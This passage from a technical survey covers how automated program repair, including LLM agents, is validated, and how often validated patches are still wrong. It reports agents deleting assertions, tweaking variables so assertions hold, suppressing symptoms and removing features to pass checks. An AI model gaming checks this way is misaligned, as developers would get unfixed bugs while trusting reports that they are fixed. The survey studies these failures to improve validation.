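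The bound is often the number of times the tool unrolls each loop. Suppose a function copies a user's text, one character at a time, into a buffer with room for eight characters. The ninth iteration writes out of bounds, so a checker that unrolls the loop three times misses the error.

The guarantee depends on how the checker handles executions that exceed the unrolling bound. It can add an unwinding assertion, which reports a failure if the loop could continue past the bound, so a pass shows that the bound covers every execution. It can instead assume that the loop has ended, which discards longer executions without warning. Under this assumption, if a loop always runs ten times and the checker unrolls it three times, no execution gets past the loop, and the code after it goes unchecked.

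Tihanyi and colleagues checked repairs with loops unrolled once, unwinding assertions off and a ten-second limit, because they wanted feedback fast enough for a programmer's editor. They had labelled the bugs in their dataset using unlimited unrolling and 500 seconds per program. A program whose bug first appears in a loop's second iteration could therefore be in the dataset and pass the repair check unfixed.

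GPT-4o had one attempt at each of 1,337 faulty C programs, and 1,044 of its patches (78%) passed the check. The check was inconclusive for another 56. At least three people reviewed each patch, and for one kind of buffer overflow they found all 160 validated patches correct. A bug of that kind often appears the first time the faulty line runs, which may be why such a shallow check was enough.

The pass rate was 96% for accesses below the start of an array, where the patch usually only had to handle missing input. It was 41% for accesses past the end, where the model often just raised a limit by one. One such patch changed a violated limit from 80 to 81, and the checker reported the same error again.

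ESBMC-AI checks for memory errors, arithmetic overflows and similar faults. It cannot detect faults such as SQL injection, and it has no description of what a program should do. A patch that removed a feature along with its overflow could pass, which is why the human review was necessary.

### HIPPODROME: a guarantee about data races

Static analysers can avoid a bound by summarising code instead of following executions step by step. Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues present *RacerD*, an analyser developed at Facebook that finds data races in large Java codebases. It describes each method as a list of memory accesses and records, for each access, the memory involved, whether it is a read or a write, how many locks protect it, whether other threads can run at the same time, and whether the memory is shared. It then compares these records in pairs to find accesses that can race.

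*HIPPODROME*, by Costea, Tiwari and colleagues, repairs the races that RacerD reports, and it does so without a language model. It puts each racing access to the same memory inside a `synchronized` block on one common lock, so these accesses no longer race with each other.

Adding a lock can cause a deadlock, so HIPPODROME checks each patch for deadlocks and discards those that fail. If no existing lock works, it creates a new one and places it innermost at every access. A thread holding this lock never waits for another lock, so the new lock cannot be part of a deadlock. On this basis, Costea and colleagues guarantee at least one valid patch for every race the tool detects. A valid patch removes the race and adds no deadlock.

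In Costea and colleagues' version of the bank account, `withdraw` and `deposit` read the balance by calling `getBalance` and write it by calling `setBalance`. HIPPODROME's default patch locks the accesses inside `getBalance` and `setBalance`. This removes the race but leaves the atomicity violation, so a withdrawal can still be lost. Costea and colleagues point this out and sketch a variant that holds the lock from the first access to the last. The variant would fix the account, but they offer no guarantee for it.

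Li and colleagues compared HIPPODROME with ConFixAgent on 33 concurrency bugs, using two standards. When the task was to eliminate RacerD's warnings, HIPPODROME's success rate was 100% and ConFixAgent's was 97.8%. ConFixAgent's failures came mainly from the model changing what the program did. When the task was to stop the crash, HIPPODROME repaired 21 bugs and ConFixAgent 29. Counting their results by type of bug gives this breakdown:

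| Kind of bug | Bugs | HIPPODROME | ConFixAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data race | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Atomicity violation | 22 | 12 | 19 |
| Order violation | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 33 | 21 | 29 |

In an order violation, two steps happen in the wrong order, even if a lock protects both. HIPPODROME repaired all the data races, and its guarantee doesn't cover any of the 12 bugs it failed to repair. ConFixAgent has no guarantee, but it repaired every bug that HIPPODROME did and eight more.

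HIPPODROME's correct repairs added 8.42 locks on average, compared with 2 for ConFixAgent. In a merge sort program, HIPPODROME added 39 locks and ConFixAgent added 6. Locks make threads wait for each other, and many of the extra ones probably protect accesses that never caused a problem, since Li and colleagues cite estimates that only 8% to 10% of data races are harmful.

Checking only that a patch stops the crash can also miss bugs. The test for the bank account calls only `deposit`, so PFIX, an older tool that repairs failures seen in test runs, did not fix the race in `withdraw`. HIPPODROME fixed both methods because it can find races without a test.

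The guarantee also applies only to races that RacerD reports. Costea and colleagues tested HIPPODROME on 20 confirmed races from JaConTeBe, a collection of Java concurrency bugs. RacerD reported eight, and HIPPODROME repaired all eight. Seven of the missed races involved exception-handling code, which RacerD cannot analyse, so a clean report on a patched program does not rule out races there. For C programs, Holter and Saan (2025) argue that ideally a static analysis would prove the absence of data races, because heuristic detectors keep missing vulnerabilities.

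Costea and colleagues also had to specify by hand how Java's socket operations behave before RacerD could find one race in the web server Tomcat.

The analyser itself had faults. Suppose a patch puts `withdraw` under one lock and `deposit` under another. This protects nothing, since each thread can take its own lock and proceed. But RacerD at the time recorded only how many locks protected an access, not which ones, so it would have passed the patch. Costea and colleagues changed their copy to record each lock's identity. They also found and reported a bug in the deadlock detector that their guarantee relies on.

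### A repair method that is sound and complete within limits

HIPPODROME guarantees a repair for each reported race. Rothenberg and Grumberg's method instead guarantees that it returns every minimal repair that a fixed list of edits can produce, and nothing else. The edits are small, such as replacing `+` with `−`, replacing `<` with `<=`, or changing a constant by one.

One of their examples is a C function that should add the numbers from 1 to *n*. The programmer started the counter *i* at 0 and looped while *i* < *n*, so the function leaves out *n* itself. An assertion at the end requires the sum to equal *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The method works like this:

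1. It unrolls each loop up to the bound and writes every statement as a logical constraint. It negates the assertion, so the constraints have a joint solution exactly when some execution within the bound violates it.
2. For each expression that it may change, it adds one alternative constraint per permitted edit. Choosing one constraint for each expression gives a candidate program.
3. One solver picks an untried candidate with as few edits as possible, and another checks whether its constraints have a solution.
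4. If they have none, the candidate is a repair. The method returns it and rules out all candidates that contain the same edits plus others. If there is a solution, it rules out only that candidate.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until no candidates are left.

In the example, changing `<` to `<=` is enough. The loop still starts at 0, but adding 0 doesn't change the result, so the method won't return a version that also changes the starting value.

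The method is sound because a solver has checked every program it returns. It is complete because the list of edits is finite and the method never skips a possible minimal repair. It drops a candidate only after returning it, finding a violation in it, or finding that a subset of its edits already works. If each of 20 expressions can be left unchanged or edited in one of three ways, there are 4²⁰ candidates, or about 1.1 trillion, so the method has to rule out many at once.

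Both properties hold relative to the bound. Rothenberg and Grumberg also prove that some bound is large enough for every returned program to be fully correct. Each wrong candidate has a shortest execution that violates an assertion, and since there are finitely many candidates, one bound exceeds the lengths of all these executions. The proof doesn't give a way to calculate this bound. In tests on ten faulty versions of programs with loops, such as bubble sort, manual inspection found that every program returned with a bound of 3 was correct.

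They also tried the method on 41 faulty versions of TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance program of about 180 lines. With a short list of edits it repaired 11 versions, in 2.3 seconds on average. A longer list raised this to 18 versions and 48 seconds. TCAS has no loops, so these repairs are correct on all inputs. But the specification required the output to match that of the correct version, which someone with a real bug doesn't have. The method is complete in theory, but it repaired only 44% of the bugs because the others needed edits that were not on the list.

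Restricting the search to lines that a fault locator suspects would make it faster but could make it incomplete. In *Must Fault Localization For Program Repair*, Rothenberg and Grumberg (2020) define a "must" set of locations as one that contains at least one location from every possible repair, so the bug cannot be fixed without changing at least one location in the set. They show that some traditional fault locators fail to return such a set.

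Under Rothenberg and Grumberg's definitions, a program that doesn't always terminate can also count as a repair. Suppose an edit changes `i + 1` to `i + 0` in the loop of the summing function. For *n* = 0 the loop never runs and the answer is right. For any larger *n* the loop never ends, so the program never reaches the assertion and cannot violate it. The edit therefore counts as a repair, whatever the bound. Users of the method have to keep such edits off the list or check separately that the program terminates.

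### Proofs for every input

A deductive prover needs no bound. To handle a loop, it uses an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each iteration. For the repaired summing function and *n* ≥ 0, a suitable invariant is

sum = *i*(*i* − 1)/2 and *i* ≤ *n* + 1.

The prover has to show three things:

- **It holds at the start.** Both *i* and the sum are 0.
- **Each iteration preserves it.** The loop adds *i* to the sum, which gives *i*(*i* + 1)/2, and then increases *i* by one. That is the same formula for the new *i*. The loop only runs if *i* ≤ *n*, so the new *i* is at most *n* + 1.
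- **It gives the right result at the end.** The loop stops when *i* > *n*, so *i* must be *n* + 1, and the sum is *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

This covers every *n*. But a proof of this kind can also succeed for the version with `i + 0`, using the different invariant *i* = 0 and sum = 0. Both equalities are true at the start and stay true because each iteration only adds 0. The third condition holds because the loop would stop only if 0 > *n*, which is impossible for *n* ≥ 0, so the loop never produces a wrong result. Proving termination also requires a quantity that decreases with each iteration and cannot decrease forever. The quantity *n* − *i* works for the correct program, but it never changes in the version with `i + 0`.

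A language model can help with the difficult task of finding invariants by guessing them. A wrong guess does no harm as long as the prover checks it. If the model proposes sum = *i*(*i* + 1)/2, the prover rejects it because it holds at the start but fails after the first iteration. Lemur, a system that Haoze Wu, Clark Barrett and Nina Narodytska presented in 2024, can use the model's suggestion as a temporary assumption. It is sound because it accepts the program only after proving that suggestion too. The model therefore affects how often Lemur finds a proof, but not whether the proof is valid.

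The same division of labour works for repair. *Specification-Guided Repair of Arithmetic Errors in Dafny Programs using LLMs* (2025) uses Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, in which programmers write specifications next to the code. The system uses the specification to locate an arithmetic bug, asks a model for a fix, and treats the specification as the oracle. It identified the faulty line in 89.7% of cases. Of the four models tested, GPT-4o mini wrote valid patches most often, and Llemma 7B, which was trained for mathematics, did worst. The system had trouble with `while` loops because its reasoning covered only partial correctness, meaning that the result is right if the program finishes.

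### Specifications that are too weak

Even a complete proof guarantees little if the specification is too weak. Suppose the specification for an absolute-value function requires only that the result is never negative, and the faulty function returns *x* unchanged. The prover has to show that *x* ≥ 0 for every integer *x*, which is false for −1, so the proof fails. If a model then proposes `return 0`, the prover only has to show that 0 ≥ 0, and the patch passes.

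The repair has made the function worse, because the original was correct for all non-negative numbers and the new one is correct only for zero. Neither a larger bound nor a better prover would expose the error, because the patch meets the specification.

The missing requirement is that the result must be either *x* or −*x*. With it, `return 0` fails at *x* = 5. Since the result also can't be negative, it must be *x* when *x* is positive and −*x* when *x* is negative. For zero, the two are the same. Only the absolute-value function meets both requirements.

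Weak specifications have led people to overestimate real repair tools. According to *Towards More Reliable Automated Program Repair by Integrating Static Analysis Techniques* (2021), claims that GenProg can repair infinite loops and integer overflows were based on validation against weak specifications. If the only requirement is that a loop ends, a patch can meet it by deleting the loop.

Most code has no formal specification, so some systems ask the model to write one. *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (Chandramohan, Jancic and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Oracle on 257 Java bugs, with specifications in the JML notation. A repair tool produced plausible patches for 63 bugs without specifications, and for 75 when the model also received its own specifications after a failed attempt. The gain was largest for string-handling bugs, where the number rose from one to six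 out of 12.

But the model can make the same mistake in the specification as in the patch. In the bug Cli-3, a function has to convert text to a number, returning an integer type for "4" and a decimal type for "4.5". The model's patch always returned the decimal type. It still satisfied the model's specification, which compared only numerical values and so treated 4 and 4.0 as equal. The tests also missed the error because they used only a decimal number. In the bug Codec-10, the patch and the specification were both wrong, and again no test exposed the mistake. Chandramohan and colleagues conclude that a person has to correct either the patch or the specification.

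Their procedure for improving specifications can also end with one that doesn't exclude the bug. It runs a verifier on the buggy program and the specification, and it can stop when verification succeeds, which means that the buggy program meets the specification.

### Assumptions that make a proof empty

Some assumptions are necessary. With 32-bit integers, −2,147,483,648 has no positive counterpart, so no absolute-value function can meet the stronger specification on this input. A precondition, which limits the inputs the proof must cover, can reasonably exclude this input.

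Other preconditions make the proof worthless. If the precondition is *x* ≥ 0, the faulty function that returns *x* unchanged passes without any repair. If the precondition also requires *x* < 0, no input satisfies it, so even `return -7` passes. The proof is still formally valid because it only has to cover allowed inputs, and there are none.

One of the specifications that Chandramohan and colleagues print has such a precondition. In the bug, Codec-17, a function crashed when it received `null` (no value) instead of data. The model's specification requires a non-`null` input, which excludes the reported failure, so the unpatched function meets the specification.

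In another of their examples, the model's specification contradicts itself. The function in Cli-5 strips leading hyphens from the name of a command-line option. The specification requires a name that starts with "--" to lose two characters and a name that starts with "-" to lose one. But "--help" starts with both, so the result would have to be both "help" and "-help". A prover using this specification will reject every patch, including the correct one.

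The result is worse if the prover instead assumes the specification while checking a function that calls this one. It then takes "help" and "-help" to be equal, which is a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including that the caller is correct, so the prover could accept any patch to the caller on that path.

Several checks can expose an empty proof:

- Run the same proof on the unpatched program. If it succeeds, the specification doesn't exclude the bug.
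- Test whether the input that caused the original failure satisfies the precondition. For Codec-17, this would have shown the problem at once.
- Try to prove something false, such as 0 = 1, at the end of the function and after each call. If that works, either the assumptions contradict each other or no execution reaches that point. This also exposes a loop bound that has cut off every execution.
- Replace the patch with obviously wrong code, such as `return 0`, and see whether the prover rejects it.
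- Compare the specification before and after the repair. The model should not be able to weaken it, add preconditions, or insert statements such as Dafny's `assume`, which the verifier accepts without proof.

A prover can miss a contradiction, so a failed attempt to prove 0 = 1 doesn't show that the assumptions are consistent. A concrete input that satisfies every assumption and takes the program to the end of the function is better evidence.

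## Patches that stop the failure but are still wrong

Systems that repair security bugs usually require only that the PoC no longer cause a failure and that the existing tests still pass. This is a very weak specification, and many patches that meet it are still wrong. Most recent studies put the share between a fifth and a half, depending on the bugs, the model and how strictly the patches are judged.

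### Four kinds of wrong patch

| Kind | What the patch does | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed symptom | Adds a guard where the program crashes and leaves the cause in place | Comparing outputs with those of a correct version |
| Missed sibling | Closes one route to the bug and leaves others open | More crashing inputs |
| Rejected valid input | Refuses input that the program should handle | Tests of what the program should return |
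| Altered behaviour | Changes or removes something unrelated to the bug | Regression tests and output comparison |

Crash reports encourage symptom fixes because they name the function in which the program failed, and adding a check there will usually stop the failure. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran two AI agents on vulnerabilities from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition between autonomous systems that find and patch vulnerabilities in open-source software. When a bug caused an infinite loop, the agents often added a fixed limit on the number of iterations. The loop then ends, but the error that kept it going is still there.

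Other instances of a bug are easy to miss when the report shows only one. In the networking library mongoose, the crash reports pointed to the separate source files but not to a combined file containing the same code. The agents patched the files in the reports and left the bug in the combined file.

A guard can also be too broad. The simplest way to stop a crash on malformed input is to reject all similar input, which may include input the program used to handle correctly.

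Some patches damage features that worked correctly. Zhang and colleagues describe a patch for a vulnerability in how a Java library unpacks archives. The patch was meant to refuse links that lead outside the target folder, but it also turned harmless relative links into absolute ones. In another case, an agent removed a call that frees memory, which stopped the crash but created a memory leak.

The same mistakes occur outside security. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu et al., 2026) examined 812 model-written repairs of ordinary Java bugs and found 72.7% faulty. In 45.9% of the faulty repairs, the model misjudged where the cause was. The 72.7% includes patches that fail the tests, so it is not a false validation rate.

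### An error where PHP should return a list

PHP's `range()` function returns a list of values between two endpoints. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that crashed PHP on the call `range(9.9, '0')`, which mixes a number with a string.

PHP has a numeric code for each type, and the code for a string is 6. The function treated its two endpoints as strings if their codes added up to at least 12. But a floating-point number has code 5, which adds up to 12 with a code of 7, so the function tried to read 9.9 as a string and the interpreter crashed.

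PHP's developers replaced the sum with a separate test of each code. If either endpoint is a number, the function now produces a numeric list, so the call returns ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9. The PHP manual requires this result, since `range()` is supposed to convert mixed arguments.

A repair tool produced a different patch. It kept the faulty sum and added two checks just before the function reads the text. If either endpoint is not a string, PHP now throws an error. The patch stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it makes a legitimate call fail.

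The developers had added a test with their fix. It makes the same call as the PoC and compares the result with the ten expected numbers, so the tool's patch fails it. The two checks differ only in their oracle. More crashing inputs would not have exposed this patch, because it responds to them with an error message instead of crashing.

### A guard in the wrong half of mruby

The Ruby implementation mruby compiles a program to bytecode and runs the bytecode on a virtual machine. The compiler and the virtual machine have to agree on how to pass arguments to a function. Up to 14 arguments go into separate registers. If there are 15 or more, the compiler packs them into an array and puts the array in a single register.

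*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a vulnerability in a Ruby compiler. Ruby treats an assignment to part of a string as a function call, with the new value as one of the arguments. If the call also has a keyword argument, that argument and the new value take up two places, so the compiler should start packing arguments when there are 13 positional ones. The vulnerability arose because the compiler calculated this limit correctly, but a later line of its code used a fixed 14 instead.

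The compiler therefore did not pack the 13 positional arguments into an array. The virtual machine counted 15 arguments, so it treated the first argument as a packed array and read memory it should not have accessed.

The developers corrected the comparison in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, to make sure that the first argument really is an array. That stops the reported crash, but the compiler still produces wrong bytecode, which has two consequences:

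- **Other routines still crash.** Several parts of the virtual machine read arguments in this way, and the agent guarded only one of them. A similar assignment to part of an array still causes the invalid read.
- **Some programs get wrong answers.** If the first argument happens to be an array, it passes the new check. The virtual machine then unpacks it as if it were the whole argument list and continues with the wrong values.

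Other crashing inputs could reveal the first problem. The second causes no crash, so finding it requires knowing what the program should have returned.

### What the developers' new tests catch

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, PVBench (March 2026), that uses tests like the one for `range()`. It contains 209 vulnerabilities from 20 C and C++ projects, each with a test that the developers wrote for their own fix. Some of these tests compare the program's output with an expected result. Others check return values during execution or run a script that checks its own results. PVBench excludes fixes that added functionality, since a repair tool could not guess a new feature.

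Three repair tools made 6,270 repair attempts, running five times per vulnerability with each of two models from 2025. Of the resulting patches, 2,952 passed the proof-of-concept (PoC) test and the existing tests, but 1,250 of these (42.3%) failed the developers' new tests.

| Tool and model | Passed PoC and existing tests | Failed new tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 873 | 350 | 40% |
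| PatchAgent, GPT-4.1 | 798 | 333 | 42% |
| San2Patch, Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 215 | 50% |
| San2Patch, GPT-4.1 | 396 | 191 | 48% |
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 303 | 98 | 32% |
| SWE-Agent, GPT-4.1 | 150 | 63 | 42% |

Yu and colleagues then compared the other 1,702 patches with the developers' fixes by hand. They judged 1,266 equivalent and another 264 correct but slower or less clear. The remaining 172 were circumventions, which got around a check without fixing the fault behind it. Some allocated far more memory than the program needed, so a faulty index would still land inside the buffer. Others deleted an assertion or changed a variable just before it to make the assertion hold.

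Yu and colleagues report the 172 circumventions and the 1,250 failures separately. We added them to get 1,422 wrong patches, or 48% of those that passed the ordinary checks.

The 42.3% may be somewhat too high, because developers' tests can be stricter than the actual requirement. One test for the XML library libxml2 expects a particular error message, so a patch that rejects the same bad input in different words would fail. Yu and colleagues don't report how many patches failed for reasons like this. They did compare all 1,250 with the developers' fixes and sorted them into three groups:

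- 680 violated a specification or documented behaviour, as the `range()` patch did.
- 515 had the wrong root cause. Yu and colleagues put a patch in this group if it changed a different function from the developers' fix, which is a sign of a symptom fix but doesn't prove one.
- 55 followed poor coding practice.

Poor practice can be a serious flaw in a patch. In the compiler project LLVM, a patch was supposed to detect when adding a size to an offset exceeds the largest possible number. It did the addition first and then checked whether the result was greater than the offset. But C++ does not define what happens when signed addition overflows, so a compiler may assume it never does and remove the check. The developers instead used a function that does the addition and reports any overflow.

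The results also varied greatly between vulnerabilities:

| Patches that passed the PoC and existing tests | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| All failed the new tests | 59 (28%) |
| Some failed and some passed | 71 (34%) |
| All passed the new tests | 65 (31%) |
| There were none | 14 (7%) |

For the 59 vulnerabilities in the first row, the tools produced only false validations. In 11 of these cases, at least 19 of the 30 attempts passed the ordinary checks but then failed the new test. Agreement among many patches is therefore weak evidence that they are right, even if they come from different tools and models. A crash report that points to the wrong place for a fix can mislead all of the tools and models.

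### What more inputs and output comparison catch

Shen and colleagues measured how closely agents follow the crash report. On an older benchmark of 300 vulnerabilities, 81% of the patches from OpenAI's coding agent Codex changed a function in the crash trace, the chain of calls that led to the crash. The developers had fixed 92 of the vulnerabilities outside this chain. In 64% of those cases, Codex still changed a function in the trace, and its patch passed the PoC.

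Their own benchmark, PatchBench, consists entirely of such cases. They chose 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects whose fix lies outside the crash trace. They then moved each bug into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it, so that a model could not reproduce a fix from its training data. They prepared a reference patch for each task by hand.

Their validation has two parts. For security, they fuzz the vulnerable program for 20 minutes to find more inputs that trigger the same bug, and the patched program must run on all of them without an error. For the first ten minutes, the fuzzer stays close to the PoC's path through the code. That stage found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, compared with 4 for ten minutes of ordinary fuzzing.

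The behaviour check uses inputs that cause no error in either the vulnerable program or the version with the reference patch. On these inputs, the agent's version must run without memory errors and give the same output as the reference version. It must also pass every project test that the reference version passes. The comparison covers only the program's final output, whereas the earlier benchmark AutoPatchBench compares the state inside functions, which can differ between two correct programs.

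| Agent and model | Passed the single PoC | Passed all crashing inputs | Also preserved behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Average of 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

The top three agents pass almost every PoC but solve only slightly more than half of the tasks. Ranking agents by PoC pass rate can also give the wrong order. OpenHands passed 96.2% of PoCs with GPT-5 and 77.9% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it solved more tasks with Gemini (44.1%) than with GPT-5 (42.3%).

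Codex produced 81 patches that passed the PoC but failed the fuller validation. In 41 of them, it added a local check that other crashing inputs could bypass. Patches from other agents also removed functionality. Buttercup, a system from AIxCC, stopped an overflow in the network library nDPI by deleting the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

Too broad a guard was a less common mistake, because most of the agents' checks were too narrow.

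Comparing outputs catches errors that the other checks miss. Without it, the share of tasks counted as solved would have been 8.1 percentage points higher on average. Shen and colleagues reviewed all 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and found that none fixed the vulnerability, so the comparison had not rejected any correct patch. They also found that about 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check left part of the root cause in place.

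These rates apply to bugs whose cause is far from the crash. In the older benchmark, 92 of the 300 bugs (about 31%) were of this kind. An agent would probably do better on an ordinary mix of bugs, where a fix near the crash is more often the right one.

### Fixes that need changes in several places

Fixing some vulnerabilities requires changes to several files, functions or code paths, so a patch that changes only one of them is incomplete. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) covers six such vulnerabilities, including "Copy Fail", a flaw in the Linux kernel that can give an attacker full control of a machine. 1Password chose recently disclosed vulnerabilities because their fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

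Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made 540 attempts per vulnerability, with varying settings and prompts. Some prompts deliberately gave wrong information about the cause or the fix. 1Password excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the real fix, which left 6,080 patches:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
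| Fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

1Password had expected a success rate above 67%, but the share of clean fixes was 31% when the prompts contained only correct information, and wrong guidance lowered it to 15%. According to CyberScoop, the researchers wrote that the models "often addressed only a subset of vulnerable code paths".

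More than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability were fragile. In the Spring AI framework, user text could reach a component that evaluates it as code. Both models often tried to neutralise certain characters in the text, which blocks the known attack but may not stop one written differently. A robust fix replaces the component with a restricted version that cannot run dangerous code.

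The study's results on six difficult vulnerabilities are weak evidence about ordinary ones, and the success rate varied widely even among these six. The average also depends on how many prompts contained wrong information, which 1Password chose. After publication, 1Password received feedback that its tool settings and cost limits may have reduced the models' performance.

The grading is also open to question. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post about the original paper from August, states that the two tested models graded the patches and agreed with human reviewers only 65.9% of the time. It also states that the official fix for Copy Fail, which served as the answer key, contained an error. According to the post, 248 patches repeated this error, and the graders detected it in only 24 of them.

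If that is right, the true share of clean fixes could be below 26%. 1Password updated the study in October, but the 26.0% and 53.9% shares are the same ones criticized in the post, so the criticism still applies.

### Where the figure of 16% to 38% comes from

Shen and colleagues write that patches from Team Atlanta's system, which won AIxCC, and from the coding agent Claude Code can pass all automatic validation even though 16% to 38% of these systems' patches are semantically wrong. The two percentages come from Zhang and colleagues' analysis, but they measure different things.

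In the competition final, 83.8% of the patches that Team Atlanta submitted counted as accurate, which leaves 16.2% that did not. Before submitting each patch, the team's system checked that the program compiled, ran the project's tests, replayed PoCs and asked a language model to judge the patch. The organisers then tested each patch against the PoCs that all the teams had found.

Accuracy in the competition also depended on a team's strategy. Fuzzing Brain's was 23.3% and Theori's was 31.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute these low rates mostly to bursts of invalid submissions on one or two challenges, which probably occurred because the systems generated patches in parallel and removed too few duplicates. Shellphish reached 100%, perhaps because it filtered strictly and fuzzed each patched program for five minutes.

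The 38% comes from a laboratory test of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Zhang and colleagues gave it the PoCs for the competition's 63 vulnerabilities. Its patches passed the automatic checks for 53 of them, and two experts judged 20 of those 53 wrong (37.7%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 51%. A simpler agent called MultiRetrieval did worse, with 26 wrong out of 57 (46%).

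The 16% and 38% figures come from different systems and different tests, so they are not the ends of a range for one quantity.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports a later experiment on the same 63 vulnerabilities, using ten combinations of agents and models that were current in February 2026. Reviewers found that about 20% of the validated patches were wrong for the best combination and about 40% for the worst. The best combination correctly fixed about 45 vulnerabilities, compared with 33 for Claude Code a year earlier. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between them could be due to chance.

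Team Atlanta sorted the 145 wrong patches by type, assigning some patches to more than one. The most common type was altered or broken functionality (55 patches), followed by symptom fixes (38) and incomplete guards (28).

Another 15 patches misused a function or type. In the network analyser Wireshark, for example, many patches relied on a function that returns the length stated in the packet. The sender can choose that number, so a program cannot safely use it to decide how much memory to read or write.

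Human judgement is the strictest check in these experiments, but in four cases the reviewers could not agree on whether the patch was wrong.

### Why these rates cannot be pooled

Among ConFixAgent's validated patches, 5.4% were wrong, including 3.1% that changed the program's meaning. This is much lower than the figures above, but the studies differ in almost everything that affects the result.

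| Patches | What they had passed | Who or what judged them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConFixAgent | 100 runs in JPF | Human reviewers | 5.4% |
| Claude Code in the AIxCC analysis | PoC and existing tests | Two experts | 38% |
| PVBench, all tools | PoC and existing tests | New tests, then human reviewers | 48% |
| 1Password | No check, since all attempts count | Language models, according to flyingpenguin | 74% |

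The 74% figure from 1Password includes patches that replaying the PoC might have rejected, as well as patches that fixed the vulnerability but changed other behaviour, so it is not a false validation rate.

The bugs also differ, since ConFixAgent repaired Java concurrency bugs that JPF had already triggered, while PVBench contains memory errors and similar faults in large C and C++ projects. PVBench's vulnerabilities are public and up to ten years old, so the models may have memorized some of the fixes. On the older benchmark that Shen and colleagues examined, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own. Memorized fixes are more likely to be correct, so the same tools might produce more false validations on new bugs.

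Pooling the patches would also give some vulnerabilities far too much weight. Of the 9,032 patches in PVBench and 1Password's study combined, two thirds concern the same six vulnerabilities. Repeated attempts at one bug show how well a model handles that bug, but they are not independent tests of its ability to repair software.

The choice of checker alone can make a large difference. The following figures use the same 213 Codex patches from PatchBench and are based on the assumption that every patch the full validation rejected was wrong. They also count the nine patches that passed it but left part of the cause unfixed.

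| Checker | Patches that pass | Wrong patches among them |
|---|---|---|
| The single PoC | 207 | 90 (43%) |
| All crashing inputs | 174 | 57 (33%) |
| All of PatchBench's checks | 126 | 9 (7%) |

With the same agent, model and bugs, Codex's false validation rate is close to ConFixAgent's 5.4% under the strictest checker and about six times as high under the weakest. But the strictest checker needs a reference patch, which doesn't exist when a system is repairing a bug for the first time.

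## How retries and feedback change the odds that a passing patch is correct

On PatchBench, a stricter checker made Codex's validated patches far more reliable, although the candidate patches were the same. The number of attempts also matters. Most repair systems try again when a patch fails, and ConFixAgent allows five attempts per bug. Each retry may produce a correct patch or a wrong one that passes the checker.

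### One bug, independent attempts

Suppose a model writes patches for one bug and starts afresh each time, without seeing what happened to earlier candidates. Let *q* be the chance that a candidate is correct, *s* the chance that a correct candidate passes, and *a* the false acceptance rate. A candidate is correct and passes with probability *qs*, and is wrong and passes with probability (1 − *q*)*a*. The chance that a passing patch is correct is one minus the false validation rate, so the earlier formula gives, for this bug,

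*qs* / (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*a*).

Before the check, the odds that the patch is correct are *q* to 1 − *q*. A pass multiplies them by *s*/*a*, where *s* is the fraction of correct patches the checker accepts and *a* is the fraction of wrong patches it accepts. If the model is right 60% of the time, the odds start at 1.5 to 1. A checker that accepts every correct patch and 5% of wrong ones multiplies them by 20, which gives 30 to 1, or about a 97% chance that the patch is correct.

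For this bug, a patch that passes at attempt 40 is as likely to be correct as one that passes at the first attempt. Let *v* = *qs* + (1 − *q*)*a* be the chance that a candidate passes, and suppose the system stops at the first pass. The chance that it stops at attempt *k* is (1 − *v*)^(*k* − 1) · *v*, and the chance that it stops there with a correct patch is (1 − *v*)^(*k* − 1) · *qs*. Dividing the second by the first gives *qs*/*v* for every *k*.

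Retrying does raise the chance of getting a correct patch, but only up to a ceiling. After *N* attempts, that chance is

(*qs*/*v*) · (1 − (1 − *v*)^*N*),

which approaches *qs*/*v* as *N* grows. If the model's candidates are right only 1% of the time and the checker is the one above, the ceiling is 17%. No number of retries gets past it, because a wrong patch usually passes before a correct one turns up.

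Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the same formula holds for a system that makes all *N* attempts and then picks one of the passing candidates at random. So for a single bug, choosing at random among several passing patches is no better than taking the first.

### Why retries lower the odds across many bugs

Real bugs differ in difficulty, which changes the result. Suppose half the bugs are easy, with *q* = 0.6, and the other half are hopeless, with *q* = 0. The checker accepts every correct patch and 5% of wrong ones, and the system stops at the first patch that passes.

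| Tries allowed | Bugs with a validated patch | Bugs correctly repaired | Validated patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 30% | 90% |
| 5 | 61% | 48% | 79% |
| 10 | 70% | 48% | 69% |
| 50 | 96% | 48% | 50% |

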